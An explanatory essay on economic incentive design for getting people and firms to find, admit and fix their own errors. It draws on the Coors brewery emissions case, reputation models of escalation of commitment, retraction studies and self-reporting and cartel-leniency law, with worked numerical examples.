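# Designing incentives so that finding, admitting and fixing errors pays

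## What it takes for correcting an error to pay

Designing incentives for error correction means writing rules, contracts and payments so that people do best by looking for their own mistakes, admitting them and fixing them. The subject belongs mostly to economics and draws on work about employment contracts, law enforcement, auditing and forecasting. It exists because the usual incentives discourage correction. The person who makes a mistake tends to know about it first. They face an immediate penalty and repair bill if they admit it, but if they stay silent they face trouble only if somebody finds out, and much of the harm from leaving the mistake uncorrected falls on other people.

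A dispute about spilled beer in Colorado is a fairly clear example of the problem. In 1992 the Coors Brewing Company completed a review of the air pollution from its brewing. The review took 18 months and cost $1.5 million, according to Volokh (1997), in *Carrots over Sticks*, a magazine article in favour of legal protection for such reviews. Until then regulators had thought of brewing as clean. A California study had estimated that making 20.7 million barrels of beer a year released about 42 tons of volatile organic compounds, chemicals that evaporate easily and help to form ozone. In brewing the main one is ethanol, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Emission Factor Documentation for AP-42 Section 9.12.1 Malt Beverages* (1996). Coors made about 20 million barrels and found that it was releasing 650 to 750 tons, according to Volokh, or nearly 850, according to *Moving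 Beyond the Body Count and Toward Compliance* (1995), a student note in the Vermont Law Review. Much of this came from beer spilled during production, packaging and disposal.

After Coors told the state about its emissions, the Colorado Department of Health fined the company $1.05 million on July 22, 1993, the largest fine it had ever levied for air pollution. Of the 189 violations listed in the order, 156 concerned missing notices and permits. In February 1994 the two sides settled for $237,000, made up of a $100,000 penalty and the $137,000 that the state estimated Coors had saved by not preventing the pollution (Creighton 1996, *Colorado's Environmental Audit Privilege Statute*). Coors also agreed to spend millions on control equipment.

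Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, present this as a case of a firm punished for its honesty, and write that the agency would never have known of the violations without the company's own work. But the department said it had long suspected the brewery and had issued permits in 1990 and 1991 on the understanding that Coors would carry out a full analysis; the law required Coors to report the results in any case. The disagreement matters because what Coors risked by staying silent depends on how likely the state was to find out anyway.

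### The terms, applied to the brewery

In economic terms, the health department was the principal, the party that sets the rules and wants errors corrected, here on behalf of the public. Coors was the agent, the party that acts under those rules and usually knows more about its own errors than the principal does. "Error" covers honest mistakes, violations and failing decisions, so long as the principal would gain from their correction. Coors had private information about its drains and fillers, meaning information the state lacked. Before the review, even Coors didn't have most of it.

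A mechanism is a set of rules that determines what each party gets for each report or action. Colorado's mechanism consisted of permit duties, fines, and whatever discount the department chose to give a firm that came forward. Economists call a mechanism incentive compatible when each agent's best choice under it is to report honestly, or to do whatever else the principal intends. Participation is a separate requirement, because an agent that is free to stay out will join only if joining leaves it no worse off. A firm can stay out of a voluntary review by not ordering one, so a rule whose terms treat reviewed firms well may still attract no firms.

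Threats can fail because of limited liability, which is a cap on what an agent can be made to pay or lose. A company can pay no more than it owns, and an employee can lose a job but can seldom make good a large loss, so threats stop working beyond some size. Promises can fail for lack of commitment, which is the principal's ability to bind itself to a promise that it may later want to break. Once a firm has confessed, the state has the evidence and can collect a fine with little effort, and any firm with a lawyer can foresee this. Since 1986 the EPA had had a policy of not "routinely" asking for companies' environmental reviews, but Creighton reports that Coors described this as "small comfort". In 1994 Colorado's legislature made a firmer promise by passing a law that presumed a firm immune from civil penalties for violations it disclosed voluntarily, unless the department proved otherwise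 before a commission. But the law bound only the state, and Volokh reports that the EPA suggested it might bring its own cases in states with highly protective laws.

### Looking, reporting and fixing

Finding, admitting and fixing an error are three choices, and an agent can make one without the others. Hester (2022) observes that the freedom not to investigate and the freedom to withhold findings shape behaviour as powerfully as duties to disclose do.

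When deciding whether to look for errors, the agent compares what it expects to pay in ignorance with the cost of a review plus what it expects to pay once it knows the result. A review creates documents and informs employees, which can make the principal more likely to find whatever the agent leaves unfixed. Pfaff and Sanchirico build a model of self-investigation on this point. Colorado's attorney general, Gale Norton, said of the rules before 1994 that "ignorance was rewarded". In a 1995 survey that Volokh cites, nearly two-thirds of the companies that already ran environmental reviews said they would expand them if they faced no penalties for problems they found, reported and corrected. Those companies had an interest in giving that answer, so the number deserves little weight, though the direction is what one would expect.

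Creighton thinks existing duties already gave firms more reason to look for violations than to avoid looking. A state prosecutor had warned that firms without reviews could face criminal charges after a major spill, and a firm that knowingly leaves a violation uncorrected can be criminally liable. This seems only half right, because the threat of punishment for ignoring a known violation also gives firms a reason not to look, and the prospect of charges after a major spill gives them little reason to look for vapour that nobody can see.

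Deciding whether to report an error involves a different comparison. A self-report is an agent's disclosure of its own error before anyone else has found it. The agent weighs the penalty after a self-report, plus any repair that the principal then orders, against the full cost of getting caught multiplied by the detection probability. The detection probability is the chance that the principal finds an unreported error anyway. Cynthia Goldman, the lawyer who wrote Colorado's bill, thought this probability was low. In Westword's *Pollution Absolution*, she said of the health department, which had a backlog, "It would be impossible for them to find everyone."

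An agent deciding whether to fix an error weighs the cost of the repair against the expected penalties it would remove. In Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, a firm can safely make the repair without reporting it, because the repair ends the harm and the firm owes nothing afterwards. In practice, a firm often remains in violation after the repair. New equipment at Coors, for example, would not have supplied the notices that the company should have filed years before. Reporting an error also doesn't guarantee a complete repair. According to Bloomberg Law, the Coors brewery in Golden still emitted more than 100 tons a year when Colorado later wrote rules aimed specifically at spilled beer.

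### A worked example

Suppose an agent knows of an error that costs 20 to repair. If the agent does nothing, the principal finds the error with probability 0.3, and the agent must then pay a penalty of 80 plus the 20 for the repair. Doing nothing therefore costs 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average. Admitting the error costs 70, a penalty of 50 plus the repair, which is 40 more than doing nothing. If the agent repairs the error without admitting it, the principal may still find out and impose the penalty of 80, so the average cost is 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 44. That is less than the cost of admitting the error but more than the cost of doing nothing.

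Write r for the penalty after a report, c for the cost of repair, p for the detection probability and S for the total cost of getting caught. Admission pays when

r + c ≤ p × S

The principal can get the agent to report the error instead of staying silent in three ways. It can cut the penalty after a report to 10 or less, so that admission costs at most 30. It can inspect more often to raise the detection probability to 0.7 or above, so that silence costs at least 70 on average. Or it can leave the penalty at 50 and pay the agent 40 or more for the report. These thresholds assume that the agent cares only about average costs and reports when the two options are tied. An agent that dislikes gambles would report even if admission cost slightly more on average than silence.

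| Rule | Stay silent | Repair quietly | Admit and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 44 | 70 |
| Penalty after a report cut to 10 | 30 | 44 | 30 |
| Detection probability raised to 0.7 | 70 | 76 | 70 |
| Payment of 40 for the report | 30 | 44 | 30 |
| Penalty after a report cut to 0 | 30 | 44 | 20 |

Cutting the penalty costs the principal little, but even removing it may not be enough. If the repair cost 40 instead of 20, an agent would do better to stay silent than to admit the error even with no penalty, and only a payment or more detection would help. The Coors case may be closer to this than the argument over the fine suggests. Coors owed the state $237,000 but agreed to spend millions on equipment, so the repair bill probably mattered more than the penalty to a brewer deciding whether to follow its example.

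Raising the cost of getting caught, instead of the chance of detection, works only if the firm has enough to lose. With detection left at 0.3, getting caught would have to cost about 233 for silence to cost 70 on average. Under limited liability, a firm worth 150 can lose no more than that, so silence costs it at most 0.3 × 150 = 45 on average, and it will go on hiding the error however large the legal fine is.

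### What "locally" rules out

All these comparisons are local. A choice is locally rewarding if it is best for the agent at the moment of choosing, given the rules and everyone else's behaviour. Many of the usual arguments for admitting errors don't meet this standard.

Appeals to the common good are the clearest example of an incentive that fails. Coors's review helped other people considerably by showing that the official picture of a whole industry's emissions was wrong. The EPA lists *Can and Bottle Filler Vent Volatile Organic Compound Test* (1992), which Air Pollution Testing, Inc. carried out for Coors, among the references for its national emission factors. Other brewers got the knowledge for free, as Volokh points out, and paid no fines. None of this value appeared in Coors's accounts. Some companies do care about benefits to others, but a mechanism that depends on the agent caring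 does not solve the incentive problem.

Benefits that arrive too late fail for a similar reason. Coors officials said the immunity bill would have helped them, but the state had already fined the company. Likewise, a manager does not benefit if honesty today spares the firm a scandal in ten years, when somebody else has the job. The prospect of more sensible rules also gives a single brewer no incentive to report. Regulators might well write such rules if every brewer reported, but each brewer takes the others' behaviour as given, and its own report would not be enough to change the rules.

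Coors did report, perhaps because it thought the law left it no choice or because it did not expect the fine, which infuriated its officials. But a mechanism should be judged by what other firms do once they learn of such a fine. The company's director of environmental control was hardly neutral, but he raised the right concern when he said that the fine "will discourage others from fully assessing their operations".

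### The price of the original error

Reducing the penalty for reported errors can also make the agent less careful, which the table does not show. Suppose that, before any error occurs, the agent can take a precaution that costs 25 and is certain to prevent it. Under the starting rules, the agent would stay silent about an error and lose 30, so the precaution is worth taking. Cutting the penalty after a report to 10 doesn't change this, since the error still costs the agent 30. With no penalty, the error costs 20, so the agent does better to skip the precaution, let the error happen, and report it. Paying for reports can do more damage. If the penalty stays at 50 and the principal pays more than 70 for a report, the agent profits from every error.

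If the penalty for an admitted error is cut only to 10, nobody has a reason to look for errors. Suppose an agent thinks it as likely as not that it has made an error, and a review costing 5 would settle the question. If it finds an error and admits it, it pays 30. An error also costs it 30 on average if it never looks, so the review would save it nothing. The penalty has to fall to zero before finding an error saves the agent 10, which at even odds just covers the cost of the review. But in this example, cutting the penalty to zero also makes carelessness worthwhile.

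The EPA raised this kind of objection to Colorado's law, which it said would let violators keep "all the economic benefits of even the most serious violations". Under its own policy of December 1995, the agency can waive the punitive part of a fine for a firm that finds, discloses and corrects a violation, but it kept the right to take back whatever the firm gained by not complying. The $137,000 in the Coors settlement was a charge of this sort. In the example, the agent would be charged the 25 it saved by skipping the precaution. The agent no longer gains from carelessness, since admitting the error now costs 25 + 20 = 45. But silence still costs 30, so the agent goes back to hiding the error.

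Pfaff and Sanchirico's solution is to impose higher fines on firms that have not investigated. They were responding to the legal scholar David Dana, who had argued that immunity for self-audits weakens the incentive to prevent violations, and who also favoured higher fines for violations that outsiders detect. A cruder version of their solution raises the cost of getting caught for everyone who stays silent. If that cost goes from 100 to 150, silence costs 45, admission is no worse, and the precaution at 25 is still the cheapest course. To make the review worth its cost of 5 as well, silence has to cost 55, which requires a sanction of about 183. A firm worth 150 cannot pay that, so the principal has to make up the difference with better detection or its own money.

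## Why people hide errors and keep failing decisions

Coors risked a fine, which the state sets and can waive. Most people who admit a mistake at work face no fine, but they risk their reputation. Whoever hires, promotes or votes for them may decide they are less able than they seemed. Whoever sets the incentives cannot easily waive this penalty, because it consists of what other people believe.

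Psychologists call the habit of putting more resources into a failing course of action "escalation of commitment". They have mostly explained it by flaws in reasoning or a need to justify earlier choices. In *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect*, Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut (1989) proposed that a manager who reasons soundly can also persist, because reversing would damage his prospects.

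### The manager who finds out late

In their model, a manager runs his own small firm and chooses between two projects. Each project suits one of two equally likely states of the world. Some managers see the true state before they choose. The rest choose blindly and learn the state once the project is under way. Talented managers are more likely to see it early, but nobody, including the manager, knows for certain who is talented. Later he looks for a job. Employers can see which projects he ran and what they earned, but not what he knew or when he knew it.

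A manager who knew early which project was right never needs to switch, so switching proves that a manager found out late. Employers then lower their estimate of his talent and offer him less. If he stays with the wrong project, they can't tell him apart from a manager who chose well. Even if the project then earns little, he looks better than if he had switched, because well-chosen projects sometimes do badly too.

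The manager's gain from switching is

J = (high earnings − low earnings) × (Pm − Pu) − C

where Pm is the chance of high earnings when the project suits the state, Pu is the chance when it doesn't, and C is the cost of switching. If high earnings exceed low earnings by 200, the two chances are 0.7 and 0.3, and switching costs 40, then J is 200 × 0.4 − 40 = 40. The manager switches only if this exceeds F, the future wages he expects to lose by switching. If employers could see everything he saw, F would be zero and he would always switch.

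This manager owns the firm, so he bears the whole cost of staying with the wrong project, yet he may still stay with it. A hired manager who bears only part of that cost has even less reason to switch. In the model, employers can't solve the problem by offering performance pay that only talented managers would accept. Because of limited liability, wages cannot fall below zero, and performance is measured imprecisely, so untalented managers want the same contract.

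The model can also produce behaviour that looks like the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue something because of what one has already spent on it. Kanodia and colleagues suggest an extension in which the manager may discover the truth at any of several stages. The later he discovers it, the more he has spent and the worse the discovery reflects on him. He would therefore switch early in a project but not late, and an onlooker might think he was continuing because of the money already spent.

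### How much a reversal costs

A simpler example lets us calculate the loss. Suppose observers think an agent is equally likely to be able or less able. Able agents' projects succeed 80% of the time, and less able agents' projects 40%. The agent learns whether the project has failed, but observers see only whether the agent continues or stops it. *Why Do Policy Makers Stick to Inefficient Decisions?* (Dur, 1999) uses this structure to study politicians.

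Suppose first that observers expect agents to stop every failing project. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

P(able, given a reversal) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25

P(able, given no reversal) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67

A reversal halves the agent's reputation, from 0.5 to 0.25. Hiding the failure raises it to 0.67, because observers take the continued project for a success. Reversing therefore leaves the agent's reputation 0.42 lower than hiding the failure would. If an agent known to be able can expect to earn 120 more in future than one known to be less able, the reversal costs the agent about 50 in expected future earnings.

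The loss is smaller if observers expect agents never to reverse. Observers then learn nothing from a continued project, so their estimate stays at 0.5. If they take an unexpected reversal as proof of failure, they still lower it to 0.25, and the agent loses 30.

The agent stops every failing project if its own gain from reversing is above 50, and none if the gain is below 30. In between, it stops some and continues others to hide the failure. At a gain of 40, it hides three failures in every eight. Observers who know this raise their estimate only to 0.58 when they see a project continue, which makes hiding and reversing equally good for the agent.

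This can be expensive for the principal. Suppose stopping a failing project saves a firm 200, and the manager's bonus is a tenth of whatever the firm saves. The manager would gain 20 by stopping, which is too little to ever make them do it. The bonus would have to be a quarter of the savings, or 50, before the manager stopped every failing project. Contracts that pay for stopping are meant to make up the difference, and a later section covers them.

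The loss also depends on how much observers already know about the agent. The following figures again assume that they expect honest reversals.

| Estimate of ability beforehand | After no reversal | After a reversal | Cost of reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 9 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 13 |

Admitting a mistake does little damage to people's reputations if they are already well established or if everybody already thinks them incompetent. Kanodia and colleagues reach the same result in their own model. People whose ability is still in doubt have the most reason to hide errors, and they will often be in the early or middle part of their careers.

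*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who adjusts an investment over time and wants to look like a fast learner. A manager with good private information should act on it boldly, so newcomers overreact to news to seem well informed. Veterans react too little, because a large change of course would suggest that their earlier bold moves rested on poor information. This seems to conflict with the table, where reversing a decision does little harm to someone with a strong reputation. Both effects could be real. A veteran whose ability nobody doubts is free to change course, but many veterans have a long record of decisions to defend and observers who are still making up their minds.

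All these results depend on assumptions about who notices failure. The worked example assumed that able and less able agents spot a failing project equally well. If able agents instead notice all their failures and less able agents notice only a quarter of theirs, able agents reverse 20% of their projects and less able agents reverse 15%. A reversal then raises the estimated probability that an agent is able from 0.5 to 0.57, so admitting an error helps the agent's reputation. The effect will vary between jobs, because finding one's own error is a good sign where errors are hard to spot but mostly shows a bad choice where everybody finds out eventually.

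### Selling a business and repealing a policy

*Why Hang on to Losers?* (Boot, 1992) applies the reputation argument to companies that should sell off a business. Outsiders can see whether a manager sells, but only the manager sees the early signs of how the business will do. Managers who care about their reputations sell too little. This creates an opening for a takeover, because a buyer who did not choose the failing business can sell it at a profit without hurting their own reputation. But Boot finds that the threat of such a takeover is credible only for firms whose assets are neither very specialised nor very easy to put to other uses, so it puts no pressure on many managers.

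Politicians who repeal a failed policy risk being voted out. In Dur's model, voters choose whichever candidate they think more likely to be competent, and they learn who the opponent is only shortly before the election. If the opponent's reputation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the incumbent's chance of re-election equals his reputation. With the numbers above, repealing a failed policy cuts that chance from 67% to 25% if voters expect incumbents to repeal failed policies, and from 50% to 25% if voters expect them never to. An incumbent who cares enough about staying in office therefore never repeals anything, even though he also cares about voters' welfare.

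The argument holds only if voters are at least partly unsure whether a policy has worked. If they already know it has failed, they learn nothing new from its repeal, and the incumbent's reputation suffers no further. Dur suggests defence policy, public investment and measures against unemployment as areas where voters often can't tell. He also considers voters who get an unreliable sign of the result. A false sign of success makes the incumbent more tempted to keep the policy, because there is then more reputation to lose, while a sign of failure reduces the temptation.

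Governments even keep policies that everyone can see have failed. *Policy Gambles* (Majumdar and Mukand, 2004) models how concern for its reputation can lead a government to do this, and also to start policies that it and the voters both know are unlikely to work. In the model, a government tends to be either too cautious or too radical early in its term, and later tends to keep policies that it should scrap.

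A government can have good reason to gamble on a failing policy. Suppose voters will re-elect it only if its main policy succeeds before the election. The policy is visibly failing and has a 10% chance of recovery, so keeping it gives the government a 10% chance of winning, while repealing it guarantees defeat. If another term is worth 100 to the government, keeping the policy has an expected value of 10, and the government will keep it unless it values avoiding the public's losses at more than 10. The public's actual losses might be many times that. Early in the term the government could repeal the policy and try another, but close to an election there is no time for a replacement to show results.

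Making policies easier to change would not necessarily help. In the model of elections in Kundu (2016), *Policy Reputation and Political Accountability*, politicians keep inefficient policies even when policies are very easy to change. They also work harder because they care about their policies' reputations. A reform that stopped voters from judging politicians by their policies might therefore lead politicians to repeal more policies but work less hard.

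### Experiments and draft picks

The best-known experiment on persistence is Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). Staw asked 240 business students to play a company's financial officer. Half chose which of two divisions should get $10 million for research, then learned that the division had done well or badly. The other half learned that a predecessor had made the choice. All the students then divided a further $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had chosen a division that did badly gave it about $13 million on average. In the other three groups, the average was between about $8 million and $9 million.

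So people spent more on a failure when they were responsible for it. The reputation models would predict that these students cut their losses, since they had no employer to impress. Staw argued that people want to justify their choices to themselves. In *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects*, Wang pooled 20 laboratory experiments on sunk costs and found a large effect. Such experiments are good evidence that people persist even without a career motive, but they don't measure how much a career motive adds in a real firm. They also need to carefully separate the effect of money already spent from the effect of being close to completion, since a nearly finished project may well be worth finishing.

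Letting somebody else decide whether to continue works under either explanation, because a successor has neither a reputation nor a self-image tied up in the original choice. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) tested this remedy in a working organisation instead of with students, and found that it reduced escalation under some conditions. They found no support for a second remedy, reducing the risk that a failed project poses. Rotating staff follows the same principle as changing the decision-maker, and a later section describes a study of how rotation affects what bank loan officers report.

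Professional basketball seemed to offer a cleaner test with real money. In the draft of the National Basketball Association (NBA), teams take turns to choose new players. An early choice is valuable and can be used only once. Once a team has used it, the team should give playing time to whoever plays best. In *Sunk Costs in the NBA*, Staw and Hoang (1995) followed 241 players drafted between 1980 and 1986. Among players with similar records on court, those chosen earlier got more playing time. Each place further down the draft meant as much as 23 fewer minutes over a player's second season. First-round choices also stayed in the league about 3.3 years longer than second-round choices.

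But draft order also contains information about players. Scouts may see promise that scoring records miss, and a coach who keeps playing an early choice may be sensibly waiting for that promise to show. Fans may also pay to see a famous newcomer. Colin Camerer and Roberto Weber tested several explanations of this kind in *The econometrics and behavioral economics of escalation of commitment* (1999) and still found some escalation, but less than Staw and Hoang had. In *Are Sunk Costs Irrelevant?* (2015), Leeds, Leeds and Motomura compared players on either side of cut-offs in the draft, such as the line between the first and second rounds, where talent should differ little. They found no extra playing time for the earlier choices. Staw and Hoang's estimate was probably too high, and the basketball evidence only weakly supports the idea that teams knowingly play the wrong people.

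None of these studies measures the penalty central to the reputation models. *Career Risk and Market Discipline in Asset Management*, a discussion paper on 1,948 finance professionals, comes closer. When an investment fund closed after persistently poor results, its top managers moved to lesser jobs and lost $664,000 a year on average. Managers whose funds closed after normal results suffered no such loss, and neither did mid-level staff. This suggests that the top managers lost money because they appeared to lack ability, not because their funds closed. The loss is large enough to give a manager a reason to delay closing a failing fund. But investors could already see the poor results, so delay would have postponed the loss more than it hid the failure.

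### What admitting an error costs scientists

Scientists are a useful comparison because their errors leave a public record. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin, Uzzi and Jones, 2013) found that after a journal withdrew an article, citations to each of its authors' earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9% a year relative to closely matched papers by other people. The losses extended to papers up to a decade old, but they disappeared when the authors had reported the error themselves.

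This is encouraging, but authors who report themselves have mostly made honest mistakes, and people who commit fraud seldom come forward. Readers may have been responding to the kind of error rather than the admission. *The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) also found that a retraction reduces citations to an author's earlier work, by 10% on average. The drop was larger for eminent scientists, but only in cases of fraud or misconduct. The cause of a retraction therefore affects how readers treat the author, so a fair test of whether admitting an error helps would have to compare errors of the same kind.

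Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) surveyed 281 scientists for *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*. The scientists expected a failed replication (a repeat of a study that doesn't reproduce its result) to harm a researcher's reputation more than it did in colleagues' ratings. Colleagues also thought better of a researcher who admitted being wrong than of one who didn't. Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, found much the same in larger surveys, which included 4,786 American adults and 313 researchers. Respondents judged scientists more by how they responded to new evidence than by whether their original results were true.

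Both surveys asked about hypothetical scientists, whom respondents could judge generously without any consequence to themselves. More importantly, the failure was already public in these scenarios. Under the reputation models, admitting a public failure does little harm to the scientist because it reveals nothing new. The surveys are therefore good evidence that a scientist should concede once somebody else has found the error, but much weaker evidence about a scientist who alone knows that a result is wrong. A principal most needs a report when nobody else knows about the error.

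### If the fear is mistaken

The remedy depends on whether the penalty is real or only imagined. In the earlier worked example, silence cost the agent 30 on average and admission cost 70. Suppose the penalty after a report is really 5, but the agent believes it is 50. Admission would then cost 25, including the repair, so the agent would do better to report and stays silent only because of the mistaken belief. The principal doesn't need to change the rules. Paying 40 for a report would be wasteful, because an agent who discovered the true penalty would profit by 15 on every error.

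Mistaken fears of this kind can last a long time. People who never admit an error never find out how mild the consequences are, and those who got into trouble after confessing are easier to remember than those to whom nothing happened. The easy remedy is to publish what happened to people who reported errors, but the examples need to be of ordinary people. Organisations like to show off a famous professor or a senior surgeon who owned up to a mistake, but a junior employee can infer little about their own risk from such a case. In the table above, an agent with a reputation of 0.95 loses only 13 by reversing, while one at 0.50 loses 50.

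An organisation could find out which problem it has by telling a random half of its staff how earlier reporters fared, then comparing how many reports each half makes. If the penalty is real, publishing the facts would make things worse. A fund manager who learned that colleagues in closed funds had lost $664,000 a year would have more reason to keep a bad fund open. The employer would then have to change the penalty itself, and staff may not believe a promise to overlook admitted failures. Kanodia and colleagues note that escalation would stop if firms could bind themselves to ignore what a reversal reveals about a manager, but they knew of no firm whose contracts did so. Even if a firm kept such a promise, the manager's next employer would not be bound by it.

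## Lower penalties for those who report themselves

Governments can reduce penalties for people who report their own offences, but it is difficult to set the penalties low enough that people come forward without weakening the deterrent against offending.

### How large the discount should be

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gave the standard answer. In its model, people decide whether to do something that harms others, and some would gain more from it than others. Inspectors examine each person with probability p, and an inspection always reveals whether that person committed the act. An offender who is caught pays a fine s, which cannot exceed what the offender owns. An offender who confesses before being inspected pays r instead and avoids inspection.

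Staying silent costs an offender p × s on average, so the offender confesses if

r ≤ p × s

Suppose the probability of being caught, p, is 0.2 and the penalty if caught, s, is 100. An offender who stays silent then faces an expected penalty of 20, and will confess if the penalty for confessing is 20 or less.

Setting r at exactly 20 doesn't change the incentive to offend. Offenders who don't report themselves have a one-in-five chance of paying the full fine, so with an 80% discount the expected fine is 20 whether or not they report. With or without the discount, somebody who would gain 15 from the offence holds back and somebody who would gain 30 goes ahead.

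The state saves on inspections when offenders confess. Suppose that 300 people in a population of 1,000 would gain more than 20 by offending. Without confessions, inspectors must examine 200 people to cover a fifth of the population. If the 300 offenders confess, inspectors examine only a fifth of the other 700, or 140 people. The state collects 6,000 either way, as 20 from each of the 300 who confess or, on average, 100 from each of the 60 it would otherwise catch.

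Confession also removes risk. Many people would pay more than 20 to escape a one-in-five chance of losing 100. Someone who owns 100 and values wealth by its square root would pay up to 36, so the state could charge that much and still get a confession. Kaplow and Shavell extend the argument to prison. Suppose the penalty for getting caught is a fine of 100 plus a prison term the offender dislikes as much as losing another 50. Staying silent then means an average loss equivalent to 30, so the state can charge an offender who confesses a fine of 30 instead. The threat of prison still deters people, but nobody who confesses serves a sentence.

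In practice, inspectors make mistakes. If they miss a quarter of the offenders they examine, the expected penalty for staying silent is only 15, and r has to fall to match. Kaplow and Shavell show that such mistakes make confession more useful to the state, because the state needs more inspections to deter people and saves more whenever it can skip one. The scheme also adds work, because the state has to process every confession but would otherwise have caught only some of the offenders.

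### When the error still needs fixing

The model deals with acts that are already over. If the error still needs a repair costing c, the earlier condition r + c ≤ p × S applies, where S is the fine s plus the repair. Rearranged, it means that confessing pays if

r ≤ p × s − (1 − p) × c

With p at 0.2 and s at 100, the highest charge that still brings a confession is:

| Cost of repair | Highest r |
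|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 12 |
| 15 | 8 |
| 25 | 0 |
| 40 | −12 |

Each extra dollar of repair lowers the highest charge by 80 cents, because a silent offender has only a one-in-five chance of having to pay for the repair. Once the repair costs more than 25, the highest charge is negative, so the state would have to pay the offender to confess. All this assumes the offender already knows about the error.

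### Inspecting people who have nothing to confess

If the scheme works perfectly, all 140 inspections in the example are of innocent people, and a finance ministry could easily conclude that the inspectors are wasting money. But if offenders believe that the chance of inspection has dropped to 0.05, their expected penalty for staying silent is 5, and none of them will pay 20 to confess. The state could restore the confessions by cutting r to 5, but then the penalty for the offence would be only 5, and more people would commit it.

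So the state needs to commit both to the discount for self-reporting and to continuing inspections even when they find nothing. Judging inspectors by how many violations they find would be a mistake, because they would find the fewest when the scheme was working best. A legal duty to inspect a fixed share of firms that report nothing, chosen at random, would be more credible than setting the number of inspections in each year's budget.

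People may also confess to a minor offence to hide a serious one. Kaplow and Shavell's solution is to keep inspecting those who admit minor offences, though less often than those who admit nothing. Those who admit the serious offence need no inspection. Suppose the charge is 20 for a serious offence and 10 for a minor one, and anyone caught lying pays 100 in total. Inspecting one in nine of the people who confess to the minor offence is enough to remove the gain from lying. A serious offender who claims to be a minor one pays 10 and has a one-in-nine chance of paying another 90, which comes to 20 on average, the same as the charge for telling the truth.

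### Offenders who cover their tracks

Offenders can spend money to avoid getting caught, for example by using shell companies or destroying records. Robert Innes (2001) studied this in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*. Suppose the fine is 100 and an offender can spend 5 to cut the chance of detection from 0.2 to 0.1. Staying silent then costs 5 for hiding plus an expected fine of 10, or 15 in total. The offender won't confess if the charge for confessing is 20, but will if it is 15. The offence costs the offender 15 whether they hide or confess, so the lower charge doesn't weaken deterrence, and nobody wastes 5 on hiding.

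A discount for confession also makes high fines more useful. Without one, doubling the fine to 200 gives offenders more reason to hide, because spending 5 on hiding now saves them 20 instead of 10. If they can confess and pay 25, the same amount that silence now costs them, they have no need to hide.

Offenders may also know more than the state about how likely they are to get caught. Innes considered such differences in an earlier paper (2000). Suppose that after the offence, half of offenders learn that they left little evidence and face a 5% chance of detection, while the other half face 35%, so the average is still 20%. With r at 20, only the second half confess. Before offending, a person is equally likely to end up with an expected penalty of 5 or 20, which averages 12.5, so the discount has made the offence cheaper. Raising r to 35 brings the average back to 20, and those with strong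 evidence against them still confess. Getting everyone to confess would mean cutting r to 5, which would make the offence much more tempting. A regulator that wants to protect deterrence therefore has to accept that some of the best-hidden offences will go unreported.

### Cartels and the race to confess

A cartel is a group of competing firms that secretly agree to fix prices or share out customers. Each member has evidence against the others, so competition authorities offer full immunity from fines to the first member that confesses. The United States greatly strengthened its offer in 1993. According to Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, the European Union and many other countries then introduced similar programmes.

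In a simple example, two firms in a cartel face the same 0.2 chance of detection and a fine of 100 each. If both stay silent, each expects another 30 in cartel profit, minus 20 in expected fines. If one confesses, it pays nothing, the other pays 100, and the extra profits end. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of being first.

| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | A +10, B +10 | A −100, B 0 |
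| A confesses | A 0, B −100 | A −50, B −50 |

Firm A does best to stay silent if it is sure that B will too. But if A thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that B will confess, A does better to confess first. B can work this out, so a rumour that one firm has hired a criminal lawyer may be enough to end the cartel. Without immunity, a firm that confessed would pay its own fine, so neither firm would have a reason to confess.

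Once an investigation begins, trust between the firms no longer matters. If the investigation raises the chance of detection to 0.8, staying silent together costs each firm 50, and confessing is better whatever the other firm does. This may explain why an estimated 80% to 90% of leniency applications to the US Justice Department came after it opened an investigation. These confessions still help convict the other cartel members, but they are much weaker evidence that leniency uncovers cartels nobody suspected.

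### Whether leniency breaks up cartels

Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so researchers have to infer their number. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, used the complete set of US cartel indictments and similar charging documents from 1985 to 2005. If the 1993 reform made detection easier, discoveries should have jumped soon afterwards as existing cartels came to light. If it also deterred new cartels, discoveries should later have fallen, because there were fewer left to find. Miller tested for this pattern with a model and found results consistent with both better detection and more deterrence. However, the study relies on a single reform in a single country, and other changes in enforcement during the 1990s could have affected the number of discoveries.

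European evidence is less encouraging. Steffen Brenner (2009), in *An Empirical Study of the European Corporate Leniency Program*, found no evidence that the European Commission's 1996 programme made collusion harder. But the data ended in 2003, only a year after a major revision, so they provide little evidence about the revised programme.

Laboratory experiments can count every cartel. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), Maria Bigoni and colleagues had participants play competing sellers who set prices repeatedly and could form illegal cartels. The researchers compared play without enforcement, with fines alone, with fines and leniency, and with rewards for reporting. Fines reduced the number of cartels, and leniency reduced it further, but the cartels that survived under leniency were more stable and prices didn't fall. With rewards, participants systematically reported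 cartels, and prices fell. Participants didn't face prison or lawsuits, so the comparison between rules is more useful than the size of any effect.

Applications for leniency have fallen in many countries since the mid-2010s, and officials and lawyers disagree about why. By Miller's reasoning, a fall could mean that there are fewer cartels or that confessing has become less attractive. Private damages are a likely reason. Immunity protects a firm from the government's fine, but its customers can still sue for what the cartel overcharged them, and a confession helps them do so.

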